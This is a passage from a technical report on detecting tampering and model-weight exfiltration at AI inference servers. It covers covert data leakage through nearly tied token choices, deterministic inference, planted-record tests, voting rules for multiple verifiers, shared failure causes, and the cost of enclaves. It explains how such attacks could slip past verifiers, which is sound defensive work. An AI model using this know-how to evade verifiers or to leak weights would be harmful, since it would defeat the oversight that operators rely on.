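| OLMoE-1B-7B (experts) | 0% at 0.010 | 0% at 0.024 | 2% at 0.046 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (experts) | 0% at 0.007 | 0% at 0.017 | 0% at 0.030 |

At 500 tokens per answer, the provider in the running example sends 250 billion tokens a day. An attack at 0.030 bits per token would leak just under 1 GB a day, so stealing a 1 TB model would take almost three years. If the thief could compress the model to a sixteenth of its size, the theft would take a little over two months. Stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 17 answers. The simulated streams ended after 250 responses, so these tests do not show whether monitoring for longer would have caught the slow attacks.

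The simulated accomplice also needed to see the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which some commercial services don't provide. Withholding these probabilities would block this code, but an attacker could use a slower one that needs only the text.

The guarantee about false alarms holds only if the prompts, model, hardware and software stay as they were when the team measured the honest rates. A new kind of customer could send different prompts and cause false alarms. If an intruder was already tampering with the server during the measurement, tampering would look normal.

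### Making inference repeatable

If the server and the verifier always produced identical results, an attacker could not use near-ties to hide tampering. Karvonen and colleagues describe kernels that give the same result whatever the batch size. If both machines also use the same model, software and type of GPU, the verifier can run the model once and require an exact match. But the verifier can then use simpler code only if it reproduces the same rounding.

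The settings that force repeatability can slow the inference server; *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes them as compromising performance. The slowdown depends on which kernels the company has to replace, so the company should measure it on its own model under normal traffic.

The same paper proposes letting the server run at full speed and having the verifier imitate its rounding. It shows that software can simulate a GPU's rounding decisions exactly. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* finds that vLLM and Hugging Face's software give repeatable results if the verifier has the right information about the original run. The GPU programs must also avoid atomic functions, which let processors update a shared total in whatever order they finish.

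This suits a verifier that can run slowly, but the simulator adds code that reviewers have to audit. The verifier also needs details of the original run, which may include the other requests in the batch. An attacker who controls the server might try different batches until rounding produces the token they want, so a trusted system should record and limit the choice of batch, as it does with seeds. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* describes a related method for training, in which the trainer gives the auditor a log of rounding decisions, but on a compromised inference server the attacker would write that log.

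Rinberg and colleagues suggest a simpler change, in which the server chooses among nearly tied tokens by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order. This might reduce the attacker's choices, but rounding could still affect whether two tokens count as tied. The team would have to test whether the rule helps.

### Testing the verifier with planted records

A team should not accept a verifier until it has detected altered records that the team planted among honest ones. The operators should not know which records are altered, and nothing but the alteration should distinguish them. The faults simulated in *DiFR* are a good starting point: a wrong seed, 4-bit weights, a slightly higher temperature and an occasional random choice between the top tokens. The team should add an attacker who knows the seed and changes only nearly tied tokens, because that attack is the hardest to catch.

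One altered record may contain too little evidence for any method to detect, so the team should plant whole streams that imitate a compromised server. If the verifier catches all of 300 independent streams, the team can be 95 percent confident it would catch at least 99 percent of similar ones. The team should also run the same prompts through an honest server to measure false alarms. It should use new responses for these tests, since a threshold will look better on the data used to set it.

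Repeating the near-tie attack at different speeds shows the fastest leak that the verifier misses. The team can then use the model's compressed size to calculate how long stealing it at that speed would take, and compare this with the time the team needs to respond. Karvonen and colleagues suggest setting the threshold to accept any difference no larger than a chosen small fault would cause, such as storing intermediate results in 8 bits. That may be reasonable for checking quality, but a team worried about theft should first measure how much data an attacker could hide in differences that small.

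The team should repeat the planted tests and the measurements on honest traffic after every update to the model, inference engine, kernels, GPUs or batching. If an update makes the verifier flag more honest answers, the team should find the cause before loosening the threshold, because an intruder's changes could have the same effect.

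## Running several independent verifiers

A company that runs a single verifier, even one that catches every planted record, leaves an attacker only one machine to defeat. If it runs several, the attacker has to control enough of them to change the combined verdict. That number depends on how the security team counts the votes. How much the extra verifiers help also depends on whether one break-in can compromise them all.

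### Three ways to count the votes

The team can raise an alarm when any verifier flags a record, when a majority flag it, or only when all of them do. Suppose a company runs three verifiers that check the same records. An attacker has a 5 percent chance of controlling each verifier, and any verifier the attacker controls passes every record. A verifier the attacker doesn't control always catches tampering but also flags 1 percent of untampered records. Assume for now that these events are independent.

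Under the any-objects rule, the attacker has to control all three verifiers, which has a probability of 0.05³, or 0.0125 percent. But a single mistaken objection causes a false alarm, so the rule flags 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97 percent, of honest records.

Under the majority rule, the attacker needs only two of the three verifiers, so the probability of a successful attack is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or 0.725 percent. The false alarm rate falls to 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 percent.

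If all three verifiers have to object to raise an alarm, the attacker needs to compromise only one of them. The probability of compromising at least one is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single verifier. The rule's only advantage is that it almost never raises a false alarm.

A team that checks 12,460 records a day would get about 370 false alarms under the any-objects rule and about 4 under the majority rule. Each false alarm creates some work, but an attacker who gets past the rule can tamper every day until someone notices. A company that fears theft should therefore choose the any-objects rule and reduce false alarms in other ways. For example, the betting method of Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues keeps one verifier's chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1 percent. If three verifiers use it, the chance that any of them ever raises one is below 3 percent,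 even if the same numerical noise affects them all.

The team can also match its response to the number of objections. It might examine the record more closely after one objection and immediately cut outgoing traffic after two. The team should never let two passes automatically cancel an objection, because the objection may come from the only sound verifier left.

Safety engineers have long used the any-objects rule for machines that can stop safely. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that runs two programs and turns the signals red if they disagree. On the Airbus A310, two programs control the wing slats and flaps. If their outputs stay too far apart, the system disconnects and the crew uses backup procedures.

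### How many bad verifiers each rule can withstand

A bad verifier may pass tampered records or object to genuine ones. The table shows how many verifiers a company needs if up to *f* of them are bad.

| Rule | To catch tampering | To stop bad verifiers causing false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Any objects | *f* + 1 | No number is enough |
| Majority objects | 2*f* + 1 | 2*f* + 1 |
| All object | No number is enough | *f* + 1 |

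To withstand two bad verifiers, a company needs three verifiers in total under the any-objects rule and five under the majority rule. A bad verifier can still flood the team with objections under the any-objects rule, but this draws attention to that verifier. The team can re-run the disputed records elsewhere and take the verifier out of service if its objections prove false.

Research on Byzantine agreement gives a larger number, 3*f* + 1. There, machines have to agree on one answer by exchanging messages, although some may send false messages or send different messages to different machines. Each of the *n* machines has to decide after *n* − *f* votes, because the *f* bad ones may never send theirs. But the missing votes may belong to honest machines with slow connections, in which case *f* of the votes that arrived are false. The remaining *n* − 2*f* honest votes outnumber the false ones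 only if *n* is at least 3*f* + 1. With one bad machine among four, any three votes include at least two honest ones, but with one among three, a decision may rest on one honest vote and one false one.

A security team that collects the signed verdicts itself doesn't need this margin. It can set a deadline and treat a late verdict as an alarm, so the verifiers don't have to agree with each other. The larger number matters when nobody can be trusted to count the verdicts, such as when two rival governments each run verifiers that decide together whether to disconnect a data centre.

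If a single program counts the verdicts, an intruder who controls it can report a pass even when three verifiers object. Each verifier should therefore send its signed verdict to two separate receivers, either of which can raise the alarm.

### What a missing verdict means

A silent verifier may have lost power, or an intruder may have switched it off. The team cannot tell which from a distance, so it should count a missing verdict as an objection once a deadline has passed. Similarly, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* argues that if producing no result counted as success, a programmer could make any program perfectly reliable by having it abort every time.

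The deadline should depend on how quickly an attacker could steal the model. If a provider sends out 1 TB a day and a thief has compressed the model to 62.5 GB, the theft could take as little as an hour and a half.

Ordinary outages will trigger this rule fairly often. If each of three verifiers is down 1 percent of the time, at least one is missing for about 260 hours a year. When a single verifier is down, the team could keep the service running but lower the limit on outgoing traffic and send someone to inspect the machine. Simply relying on the other two would raise the attacker's chance of controlling every working verifier from 0.0125 to 0.25 percent.

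If a record crashes a verifier, the crash should also count as an objection. If the verifier skipped such records, an attacker could hide stolen data in answers designed to crash it.

### When one cause disables several verifiers

The 0.0125 percent figure is correct only if the attacker has to break into each verifier separately. Suppose that 10 percent of compromises have a common cause, such as a stolen password that opens all three machines. Each verifier still has about a 5 percent chance of being compromised, with 0.5 percent from common causes and 4.5 percent from separate ones. But the attacker's chance of getting past the any-objects rule rises to 0.51 percent (0.005 + 0.995 × 0.045³), about 40 times higher.

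| Rule | Tampering passes if compromises are independent | Tampering passes if 10% have a common cause | False alarms on honest records, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any objects | 0.0125% | 0.51% | 2.97% |
| Majority objects | 0.725% | 1.09% | 0.03% |
| All object | 14.3% | 13.3% | 0.0001% |

Adding verifiers barely helps against failures that have a common cause. Going from three verifiers to five lowers the chance of failure under the any-objects rule from 0.51 to 0.50 percent, whereas halving the share of failures that have a common cause lowers it to 0.26 percent. The third verifier also adds little, because the chance with two is already down to 0.70 percent. A company with two verifiers should look for what they share before it buys a third.

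False alarms can also share a cause. An unusual rounding error on the inference server may produce the same mismatch in all three re-runs. The majority rule would then raise more false alarms than the table shows, and the any-objects rule would raise fewer.

The 10 percent in this example is an assumption, and a company would struggle to measure the true share. To show with 95 percent confidence that three verifiers fail together less than 0.0125 percent of the time, it would need to run about 24,000 independent trial attacks without a joint failure. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, similarly argues that, for software on which lives depend, experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent when the required reliability is extremely high.

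### Do separately written programs fail separately?

N-version programming means writing several programs from one specification and voting on their outputs. It relies on different programmers making different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption with 27 students at two universities, who each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After passing 200 random tests, each program ran on a million more, and the researchers compared its results with those of a reference program.

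Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed 9,656 times. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the number expected from independent failures at 127. On two tests, eight programs failed.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same result in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. Two teams writing verifiers could make a similar mistake, since a verifier's main task is to compare rounded numbers. Shared mistakes appeared in programs from both universities, so separating the programmers did not prevent them. The most experienced real-time programmer also made several of the same errors as others.

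Algirdas Avizienis, a co-inventor of N-version programming, and several of his former students blamed the way the programs were developed. They objected that the programmers were students who followed no prescribed method and tested too little. In their own experiment with six programs, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance.

Knight and Leveson replied that different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults does not settle whether failures are independent. The critics had not tested whether their programs failed on the same inputs. A later NASA-led study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, tested this, and one of the critics took part. According to the reply, the study used 20 programs developed by a method close to the critics' own, and its results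 also contradicted independence. This is good evidence that a stricter method alone does not make failures independent.

Voting still helped in the 1986 experiment. The average program failed about 700 times in a million tests, while groups of three failed about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed between one and two times. A company can therefore expect a second program to catch many mistakes, but it should not multiply the two failure rates to estimate how often both will fail.

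### Shared mistakes in AI-written code

AI coding agents make it cheap to write several versions of a verifier. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment, using agents from several companies to write programs in three languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry test. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, while 115 such tests would be expected if the programs failed independently.

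Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that encloses them, which can be smaller. Using different programming languages did little to prevent such shared errors. Among 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same tests.

Having the programs vote in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68 percent of the groups never failed. Ron and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the approach is useful. But most of the improvement came from outvoting a few very bad programs, since a group in which two programs had the circle error still failed 419 times.

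The agents' mistakes also exposed an ambiguity in the specification, which did not define which of two equivalent methods to use when comparing an angle with a limit. The two methods give different answers when the values are very close. A verifier's specification should therefore define every comparison near a threshold, including the rounding.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. A single program solved its problem completely 88 percent of the time, and a vote among five raised this to 91 percent. The gain was only 44 percent of what it would have been if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from one model, the share fell to 24 percent. Asking a model to reason step by step or to find an unconventional solution made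 almost no difference. A company that wants variety should therefore use models from different developers rather than just change the prompt.

The programs' failures overlapped even more on extreme inputs, such as the largest size allowed, which an attacker is likely to try. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026), three models received the same prompts and produced largely the same security flaws. Only three of the flaws were unique to one model.

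One likely reason is that models learn from the same faulty code. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) reports that 44 percent of the bugs seven older models produced were identical to past bugs. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes are not necessarily more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, as did models from the same developer. Shared errors are also a reason to be careful about letting AI agents review one another's changes to a verifier.

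The coding experiments measure accidental failures on test inputs that the researchers generated. An attacker can search for a kind of record that every verifier mishandles and use it in every answer. A joint failure that appears once in a million random tests could therefore be enough for a theft.

### What happened on Ethereum

Ethereum, a blockchain whose participants jointly maintain a record of transactions, is a working example of independent verifiers. Participants can choose among five major consensus clients, programs that separate teams wrote in different programming languages. Each client must calculate the same result from the same block of transactions.

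*SpecTrum* (Jeong, Dan and colleagues, 2026) found 27 cases in which the clients disagreed. Jeong and colleagues reported them all to Ethereum's bug bounty programme, which had not yet assessed them when the paper appeared. The clients share an official set of hand-written tests, but the paper identified 151 conditions that these tests did not fully cover. For instance, one rule rejects a calculation if a number grows too large for its storage. The specification never states this limit as a condition and instead relies on the program to raise an error, so a developer working in another language could easily miss it.

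The disagreements show that separately written programs can expose one another's mistakes. The method detects only differences between clients, so it is little help in finding mistakes that all five share. In some cases, the clients all accepted a block but calculated different results from it, so comparing only "accept" and "reject" would have missed the problem. A machine inside the protected area should likewise compare the verifiers' scores for each token as well as their verdicts.

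On December 4, 2025, a fault in Prysm, one of Ethereum's clients, showed the danger of shared code and the value of alternatives. According to Prysm's *Mainnet postmortems*, nearly all computers running Prysm used up their resources while processing certain messages and could not respond in time. The network missed 248 of 1,344 blocks, and participation fell as low as 75 percent. Ethereum treats a block as final only when it has support from two thirds of the money participants have pledged. The other clients kept support above that level, and *How the MEV Supply Chain Reacts to Circuit Breakers* (Data Always, 2025) confirms that the network never stopped finalising blocks.

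If participants with more than a third of the pledged money had been using Prysm, the same fault could have stopped finalisation. *Proving and Rewarding Client Diversity to Strengthen Resilience of Blockchain Networks* (2024) describes client use as heavily skewed towards a few programs. It proposes paying more to participants who prove cryptographically that they run one of the less popular ones. A company with verifiers in enclaves can make a similar check by requiring a different measurement from each.

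### What to keep separate

To find common causes, the team can take each employee, password and machine in turn and list every verifier that someone who controlled it could change. If a list has more than one verifier, those verifiers are not independent. The table lists where to look.

| Keep separate | What can go wrong if verifiers share it | Practical rule |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | One dishonest administrator changes them all | Nobody has access to more than one verifier |
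| Credentials | One stolen password opens them all | Separate hardware keys and recovery procedures; no company-wide login |
| Build systems | One tampered compiler adds the same back door to each | Different build machines and compilers |
| Cloud accounts | Whoever controls the account can stop or replace them all | Separate accounts, preferably with different providers |
| Chip vendors | One hardware flaw lets an attacker forge every attestation | At least one verifier on another maker's processor |
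| Code | One malformed record takes over every parser | A second program from another team, with different libraries |
| Update dates | A bad update reaches them all at once | Update one verifier, test it with planted records, then update the next |
| Reporting lines | One executive can order every team to ignore an alarm | Teams report to different executives, and each can raise an alarm alone |

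Rinberg and colleagues treat isolation as adjustable, from access controls and containers to a full air gap. Containers are a weak way to separate verifiers because containers on the same computer share its operating-system kernel, and an intruder who takes over the kernel controls them all.

Updating verifiers one at a time delays security fixes. A team might wait a week before updating the next verifier when the change is ordinary, but only a few hours when it is an urgent fix, provided the first verifier still passes its tests.

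Separate code also makes it harder to distinguish tampering from numerical noise. For the expert-routed model that Karvonen and colleagues tested, changing the software produced larger differences than some deliberate faults did. The company can run one verifier that closely matches the inference server, with a strict threshold, and another that uses different software, with a looser threshold. Under the any-objects rule, an attacker has to satisfy both. The looser verifier would miss small changes, but it would still detect obviously false answers if an intruder made the strict one pass them.

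### What usually stays shared

Even well-separated verifiers usually depend on the same model file, logs and specification. Each team should check the model file's hash against a signed record that the other teams cannot change, so that one replaced file does not mislead them all.

Adding more verifiers does not protect against a false log, because it misleads all of them in the same way. A second logging device at another point on the outgoing path would help if different staff ran it and the two teams compared their logs.

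A mistake in the specification can appear in every program written from it. Someone who wrote none of the programs should review the specification, and an attack team should try to exploit what it permits. The planted records can contain the same mistake if the people who create them rely on the specification, so each team should also design some tests that the others do not see.

The verifiers may also share a list of records to check. If they receive it before those records are fixed in the log, an intruder on one verifier can tell the inference server which answers to leave unaltered, and the other verifiers will find nothing wrong. Drawing the records only after the log's root is published prevents this. The company can also let each verifier draw most of its sample independently and use a small common sample to compare the verifiers. If each sample is large enough to catch continuing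 theft, the verifiers don't need to check the same records.

### Each copy of the weights is another target

A verifier that re-runs the model needs the weights, so every extra verifier gives thieves another place to steal them from. Suppose an attacker has a 5 percent chance of taking control of each verifier, independently of the others, and can then take its weights. The chance of losing the weights through at least one verifier is 14.3 percent with three machines and 22.6 percent with five. Going from one verifier to three makes undetected tampering much harder but almost triples the risk of theft from the verifiers.

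The risk of weight theft is lower if each verifier can send out only its verdicts, because an intruder then has no fast way to remove the weights. Dishonest staff and people with physical access remain a danger, and each additional site adds more of both. A company whose main secret is the model should probably start with two verifiers and protect both well. A company that serves a model with public weights can add verifiers without this risk.

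Where cryptographic proofs are practical, the company can add proof checkers without making more copies of the weights, although proofs from some systems have to stay inside the protected area.

A company could also divide the model among the verifiers. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that splits a model into segments and records signed commitments to the values passed between them. With three verifiers, the company could give each one two thirds of the layers, so that every layer is on two machines. A thief would then need two machines to collect the whole model, which lowers the chance of theft from 14.3 to 0.725 percent. But an attacker with two machines would also control every check on the layers they share, so the chance of undetected tampering would rise from 0.0125 to 0.725 percent. The verifiers would also have to exchange intermediate values, and an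 intruder might use that connection to move from one to another.

### Inside teams and outside operators

If separate teams within the company run the verifiers, the weights can stay on the company's own sites and the teams can investigate an alarm quickly. The teams may still share a login system, a building and a chief executive. They can be independent enough to stop a remote intruder, but a regulator who suspects the company itself has little reason to trust them.

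An outside operator has its own staff and passwords, and the company's managers cannot simply order it to change a verdict. But if the weights move to the operator's premises, the company has to trust the operator with its most valuable secret. The operator may also depend on the company for its income.

A workable compromise is for the operator to run a verifier inside the company's building. The company guards the exits and controls the network, while only the operator can administer the machine. The machine's cage could have two locks, with each side holding one key, so that neither can open it alone. The operator sends its signed verdicts directly to whoever relies on them. The company can still cut the power or supply a false log, so the operator also needs a way to inspect the logging device.

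An operator may be lazy rather than dishonest, and report "pass" without running the model to save money. Almost all answers are honest, so these reports will almost always be right. Wang and colleagues address this problem in networks where strangers earn money by running and checking models. They require each verifier to submit some of the model's internal values, which it can obtain only by doing the work or copying another verifier. To prevent copying, every verifier publishes a cryptographic commitment to its result before revealing it. A company can use this procedure, along with planted records, to check its outside operators.

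Their network chooses a small committee to check each answer. If 30 percent of a large pool of verifiers were bad, a random committee of three would have a bad majority about 22 percent of the time, so a participant can appeal once to a new committee. The designers conclude that the possibility of appeal makes honest voting the best strategy, provided most verifiers in the whole network are honest. That conclusion depends on rewards and penalties within the network, which would not deter someone trying to steal a model worth far more than the penalty.

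Two internal verifiers with separate staff, credentials and code are a reasonable start for protection against a remote intruder. If the company also has to convince outsiders, an outside operator should run at least one verifier, and that operator's objection alone should be enough to start an investigation.

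## Working out what each approach costs

Checking enough answers to notice large-scale tampering can cost as little as $40 a day in computing. A company that re-runs 1 percent of its traffic on three verifiers might spend nearly 1 percent of its inference bill. Both figures depend on how much an enclave slows the model, and published measurements of the slowdown range from about 1 percent to more than 50 percent.

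### What an enclave costs on recent GPUs

Asad and Grunseid ran the same models on the same server with protection switched on and off. On eight B200 GPUs, protection cut the throughput of MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters, by about 3 percent. On four GPUs, the loss was about 1.5 percent. Both tests used 1,024-token prompts and 2,048-token answers.

Standard software did much worse. A small model on a single GPU lost 34 to 39 percent of its throughput under the unmodified inference engine SGLang. With a patched version, a larger model on one GPU lost a median of 1.2 percent across ten combinations of prompt and answer length, and 6.5 percent at worst.

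In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) measured the newer B300 GPU with the vLLM engine. Two dense models lost 13 and 14 percent, and two mixture-of-experts models lost 25 and 28 percent. A lightly loaded server lost only 1.1 percent, because its GPU would have been idle much of the time anyway. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports losses of 1.0 to 7.5 percent for a 397-billion-parameter model on B300 GPUs with patched SGLang.

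Most of this disagreement comes from the software. After each step, the GPU sends the new tokens back to the CPU. An ordinary engine prepares the next step during that copy. In confidential mode, the copy goes through the encrypted staging buffer and the program has to wait for it, which leaves the GPU idle. The patched version of SGLang hands the copy to a separate worker thread so the main program can continue.

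*How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) found the same difference between engines. On Blackwell GPUs, protection added about 1 percent to the delay between tokens with an engine tuned for it. With standard vLLM, it added about 30 percent under heavy load and more than 100 percent when the server had few requests.

Yin and Wang recovered much of the loss by turning off the overlap between steps. The protected server was then only 1 to 5 percent slower than an ordinary server with the same setting. But this setting slows ordinary servers too. Compared with an ordinary server at its fastest, the protected server was still 9 percent slower with a dense model and 19 percent slower with a mixture-of-experts model.

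The researchers disagree about which operation causes the slowdown. Asad and Grunseid mainly blame the commands that the CPU sends to the GPU, each of which takes about 12 microseconds longer when protection is on. Yin and Wang conclude that these commands do not explain the slowdown, and instead blame small copies of data, each of which takes an estimated 330 microseconds to set up. A builder should therefore measure the slowdown on the model and engine they plan to use.

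### Older GPUs and CPUs

Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich measured a throughput loss of 4 to 8 percent on a protected H100. They summarise the loss on CPUs as under 10 percent. On a single processor, SGX lost about 5 to 6 percent and TDX about 6 to 11 percent.

The overhead can be much higher on larger CPU servers. When the model ran across two processors, the overhead rose to between 12 and 24 percent for TDX and to as much as 230 percent for SGX. The enclave software handled memory placement poorly, so each processor often had to fetch data from the other's memory. A setting that divides a processor's memory into zones raised the overhead from about 5 percent to 42 percent. A CPU verifier should therefore use a model that fits in one processor's memory, with that setting off.

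*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports larger losses than the ETH Zurich group found on the same type of GPU. It gives gaps of 17.7 and 21.1 percent for two models, but these are percentages of the slower, protected result. Measured against the ordinary run, the losses are 15 and 17 percent. The paper recommends reserving 15 to 25 percent extra capacity. The two groups used different cloud providers, processors and models, and neither study isolates the cause of the difference.

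| Study | GPU | Throughput loss, tuned software | Throughput loss, standard or unspecified software | Authors' connection to the technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | 1.5–3% | 34–39% | Work for Confidential.ai |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | 9–19% with one setting changed | 13–28% | Work for Phala, which sells confidential computing |
| Nvidia | B300 | 1.0–7.5% | Not published | Sells the GPUs |
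| Verma and Drean | B300 | About 1% (delay per token) | About 30% to over 100% (delay per token) | Work for Tinfoil, which sells inference in enclaves |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Not tested | 4–8% | University researchers; Intel gave support and hardware |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Not tested | 15–17% | Work for Anonym, a Mozilla company |

All the Blackwell figures come from companies with a commercial interest in enclaves. The high figures for standard software are credible because they make the product look worse. The lowest figures agree across competing companies, but no independent group is known to have confirmed them.

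### Why a verifier may lose more

These tests mostly measure servers that generate long answers. A verifier does almost nothing but prefill, so its loss may be different.

On a single GPU, the difference should be small. Asad and Grunseid found that protection hardly affects the GPU's arithmetic, which takes most of the time in prefill. In their tests of a 120-billion-parameter model on one B200, the first token arrived 2 to 10 percent later with protection on.

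The relative overhead is larger for very short inputs. Schambach and colleagues ran a small model on an H200 GPU and found that the delay before the first token increased by 38 percent for inputs of 32 tokens and by 11 percent for inputs of 1,024 tokens. Two of the four researchers are affiliated with Scontain, the company behind the enclave software they used. A verifier can reduce this overhead by processing many records at once.

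Wang and colleagues also report that the first token arrived 22 and 28 percent later, but most of the delay was likely time spent in a queue, so these figures are probably a poor measure of prefill. They sent the smaller model 10 requests a second, and in a separate test the server could finish only about 1.5 a second.

A model spread over several GPUs is a harder case. In tensor parallelism, the GPUs split the work of each layer and combine their results before starting the next one. During prefill, they exchange results for thousands of tokens at a time over the encrypted NVLink connection, and computation pauses until the exchange finishes. During generation, they exchange much less data at each step.

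Asad and Grunseid kept the prompts at 1,024 tokens and varied the length of the answers. The last column shows the extra time for 32 requests, calculated from their throughput figures.

| Answer length | Throughput loss | Extra time for 32 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 14.4% | 0.8 seconds |
| 512 tokens | 10.1% | 0.8 seconds |
| 1,024 tokens | 7.0% | 1.0 seconds |
| 2,048 tokens | 1.1% | 0.3 seconds |

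For the three shorter lengths, the extra time hardly changes, which suggests that most of it comes from prefill, which happens once. A longer answer spreads this time over more tokens, but a verifier generates none. Extrapolating from the two shortest lengths to zero tokens gives about 2.5 seconds for the work before generation without protection and 3.3 seconds with it, an increase of about a third. This estimate is rough because each measurement comes from a single run and can be off by about 2 percentage points.

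Asad and Grunseid put the loss at 30 to 40 percent for poor configurations and for prefill-heavy work with short answers. Their tables support this range for poor configurations, but the highest loss listed for short answers is about 15 percent. Nvidia's results are more encouraging, since losses were smaller for prompts of 8,192 tokens than for prompts of 1,024. But each answer still had 1,024 tokens, and Nvidia did not publish the times to first token that it collected.

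A builder can avoid much of the loss by splitting the model across GPUs differently. With tensor parallelism, the loss for MiniMax-M2.7 rose from 9 to 14.5 percent as prompts grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. For a different model, whose experts were spread over eight GPUs while each GPU did its own attention calculations, the loss fell from 11 to 2 percent. But splitting the model differently from the inference server may add numerical noise.

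Loading a very large model in parts onto one GPU avoids NVLink, but the loading time then depends heavily on the software. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 59-gibibyte model into a protected B300 with the default loader, and 8.4 seconds with one they had tuned. At those speeds, a 1 TB model would take about 75 minutes with the default loader and a little over two minutes with the tuned one.

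### The Attestable Audits prices

Schnabl and colleagues give prices for running an 8-billion-parameter model in a CPU enclave, on ordinary CPUs and on a GPU.

| Setup | Price per hour | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU enclave, 4 cores | $0.38 | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Ordinary CPU, 4 cores | $0.19 | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| Ordinary CPU, 8 cores | $0.38 | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| L40S GPU, no enclave | $0.89 | 202 | $0.12 |

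At these prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. The paper's introduction and conclusion give a ratio of 21.7, but that matches the ordinary four-core CPU ($2.61 / $0.12).

The enclave was only 10 percent slower than the ordinary CPU with the same number of cores. Its price per token was more than double that of the ordinary CPU mainly because the researchers had to rent a machine twice as large to give the host its own cores.

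The comparison puts CPUs at a disadvantage. Schnabl and colleagues used four cores of a small cloud server and expect larger servers to reduce the overhead by a factor of 2 to 5. They also used llama.cpp, which Chrapek and colleagues found considerably slower than Intel's own library on newer Intel processors. However, the CPUs had the advantage of running a 4-bit version of the model, while the GPU ran the 16-bit version.

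Chrapek and colleagues found that generating text with a 7-billion-parameter model in small batches cost up to twice as much on a protected H100 GPU as in a CPU enclave. The CPU's advantage disappeared when the batch size reached 128 or the prompts grew longer. A busy verifier processes long texts in large batches, so a GPU will usually be cheaper. A CPU makes more sense for a small daily sample, or when the company wants to keep GPU software out of the trusted computing base.

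### Re-running 1 percent of traffic

Suppose a provider re-runs 1 percent of its answers on each of three GPU verifiers. Prefill costs a fifth as much as generation, and the enclave adds 40 percent to the cost. The share of the inference bill is then

0.01 × 3 × 0.2 × 1.4 = 0.0084, or about 0.8 percent.

The factor of five is an estimate within the range of 3 to 10 that Rinberg and colleagues give for prefill throughput. The cost is 1.4 percent of the bill at a factor of 3 and 0.4 percent at a factor of 10. If the enclave cuts throughput by 40 percent instead of adding 40 percent to the cost, each token costs 67 percent more, and the total at a factor of five is 1 percent of the bill.

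Prefill saves less when customers send long prompts and receive short answers, because the inference server's work is then mostly prefill too. If re-running an answer cost as much as producing it, the three verifiers would add 4.2 percent to the bill.

The provider in the running example sends 500 million answers a day, or 250 billion tokens. At the table's GPU price of $0.12 per 100,000 tokens, it would pay $300,000 a day, and the three verifiers would cost about $2,500 a day, or $920,000 a year. A larger model would cost more.

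Each verifier would check 5 million answers a day. By the sampling formula, that sample has a 99 percent chance of including at least one tampered answer even if the attacker alters only one in a million. At that rate, the attacker alters 500 answers a day, which together hold about 1 megabyte, so stealing a 1 TB model would take about 2,700 years.

The provider needs far less checking than this to stop an attacker from stealing its weights by crude tampering. Re-running 0.1 percent of traffic would cost a tenth as much and give the same chance of drawing a tampered answer if one in 100,000 is altered. Against an attacker who knows the seed and changes only nearly tied tokens, spending money on matching the inference server's hardware and software would probably help more than spending it on a larger sample.

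### Checking 460 answers a day

Looking for tampering in 1 percent of answers takes a much smaller budget. Three CPU enclaves each check the same 460 answers of 500 tokens, or 690,000 tokens in total. At $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, this costs $40.02. Repeating the check every day costs about $14,600 a year.

If 1 percent of answers are tampered with, the sample has a 99 percent chance of including at least one. If only 0.1 percent are, the chance is 37 percent on the first day and reaches 99 percent after ten days. By then, up to 10 GB of stolen data could have left a provider that sends out 1 TB of answers a day.

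The three verifiers could instead check different answers for the same $40. If 0.33 percent of answers were tampered with, the combined sample of 1,380 would have a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them. But only one verifier would see each answer, so an intruder who controlled that verifier could hide any tampered answers it drew.

The $40 estimate is based on prefill costing as much per token as generation, which probably overstates the price of a re-run. However, it leaves out prompt tokens. The table's price is also for a small model at 4-bit precision, but a verifier has to match the inference server's precision. If cost grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a 70-billion-parameter model would cost about $350 a day.

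Speed is a bigger problem than price. At 1.84 tokens a second, one of these enclaves would need almost 35 hours to process the day's sample of 230,000 tokens. Each verifier would need two such enclaves, or one faster machine, to finish within a day.

### Staff, audits and false alarms

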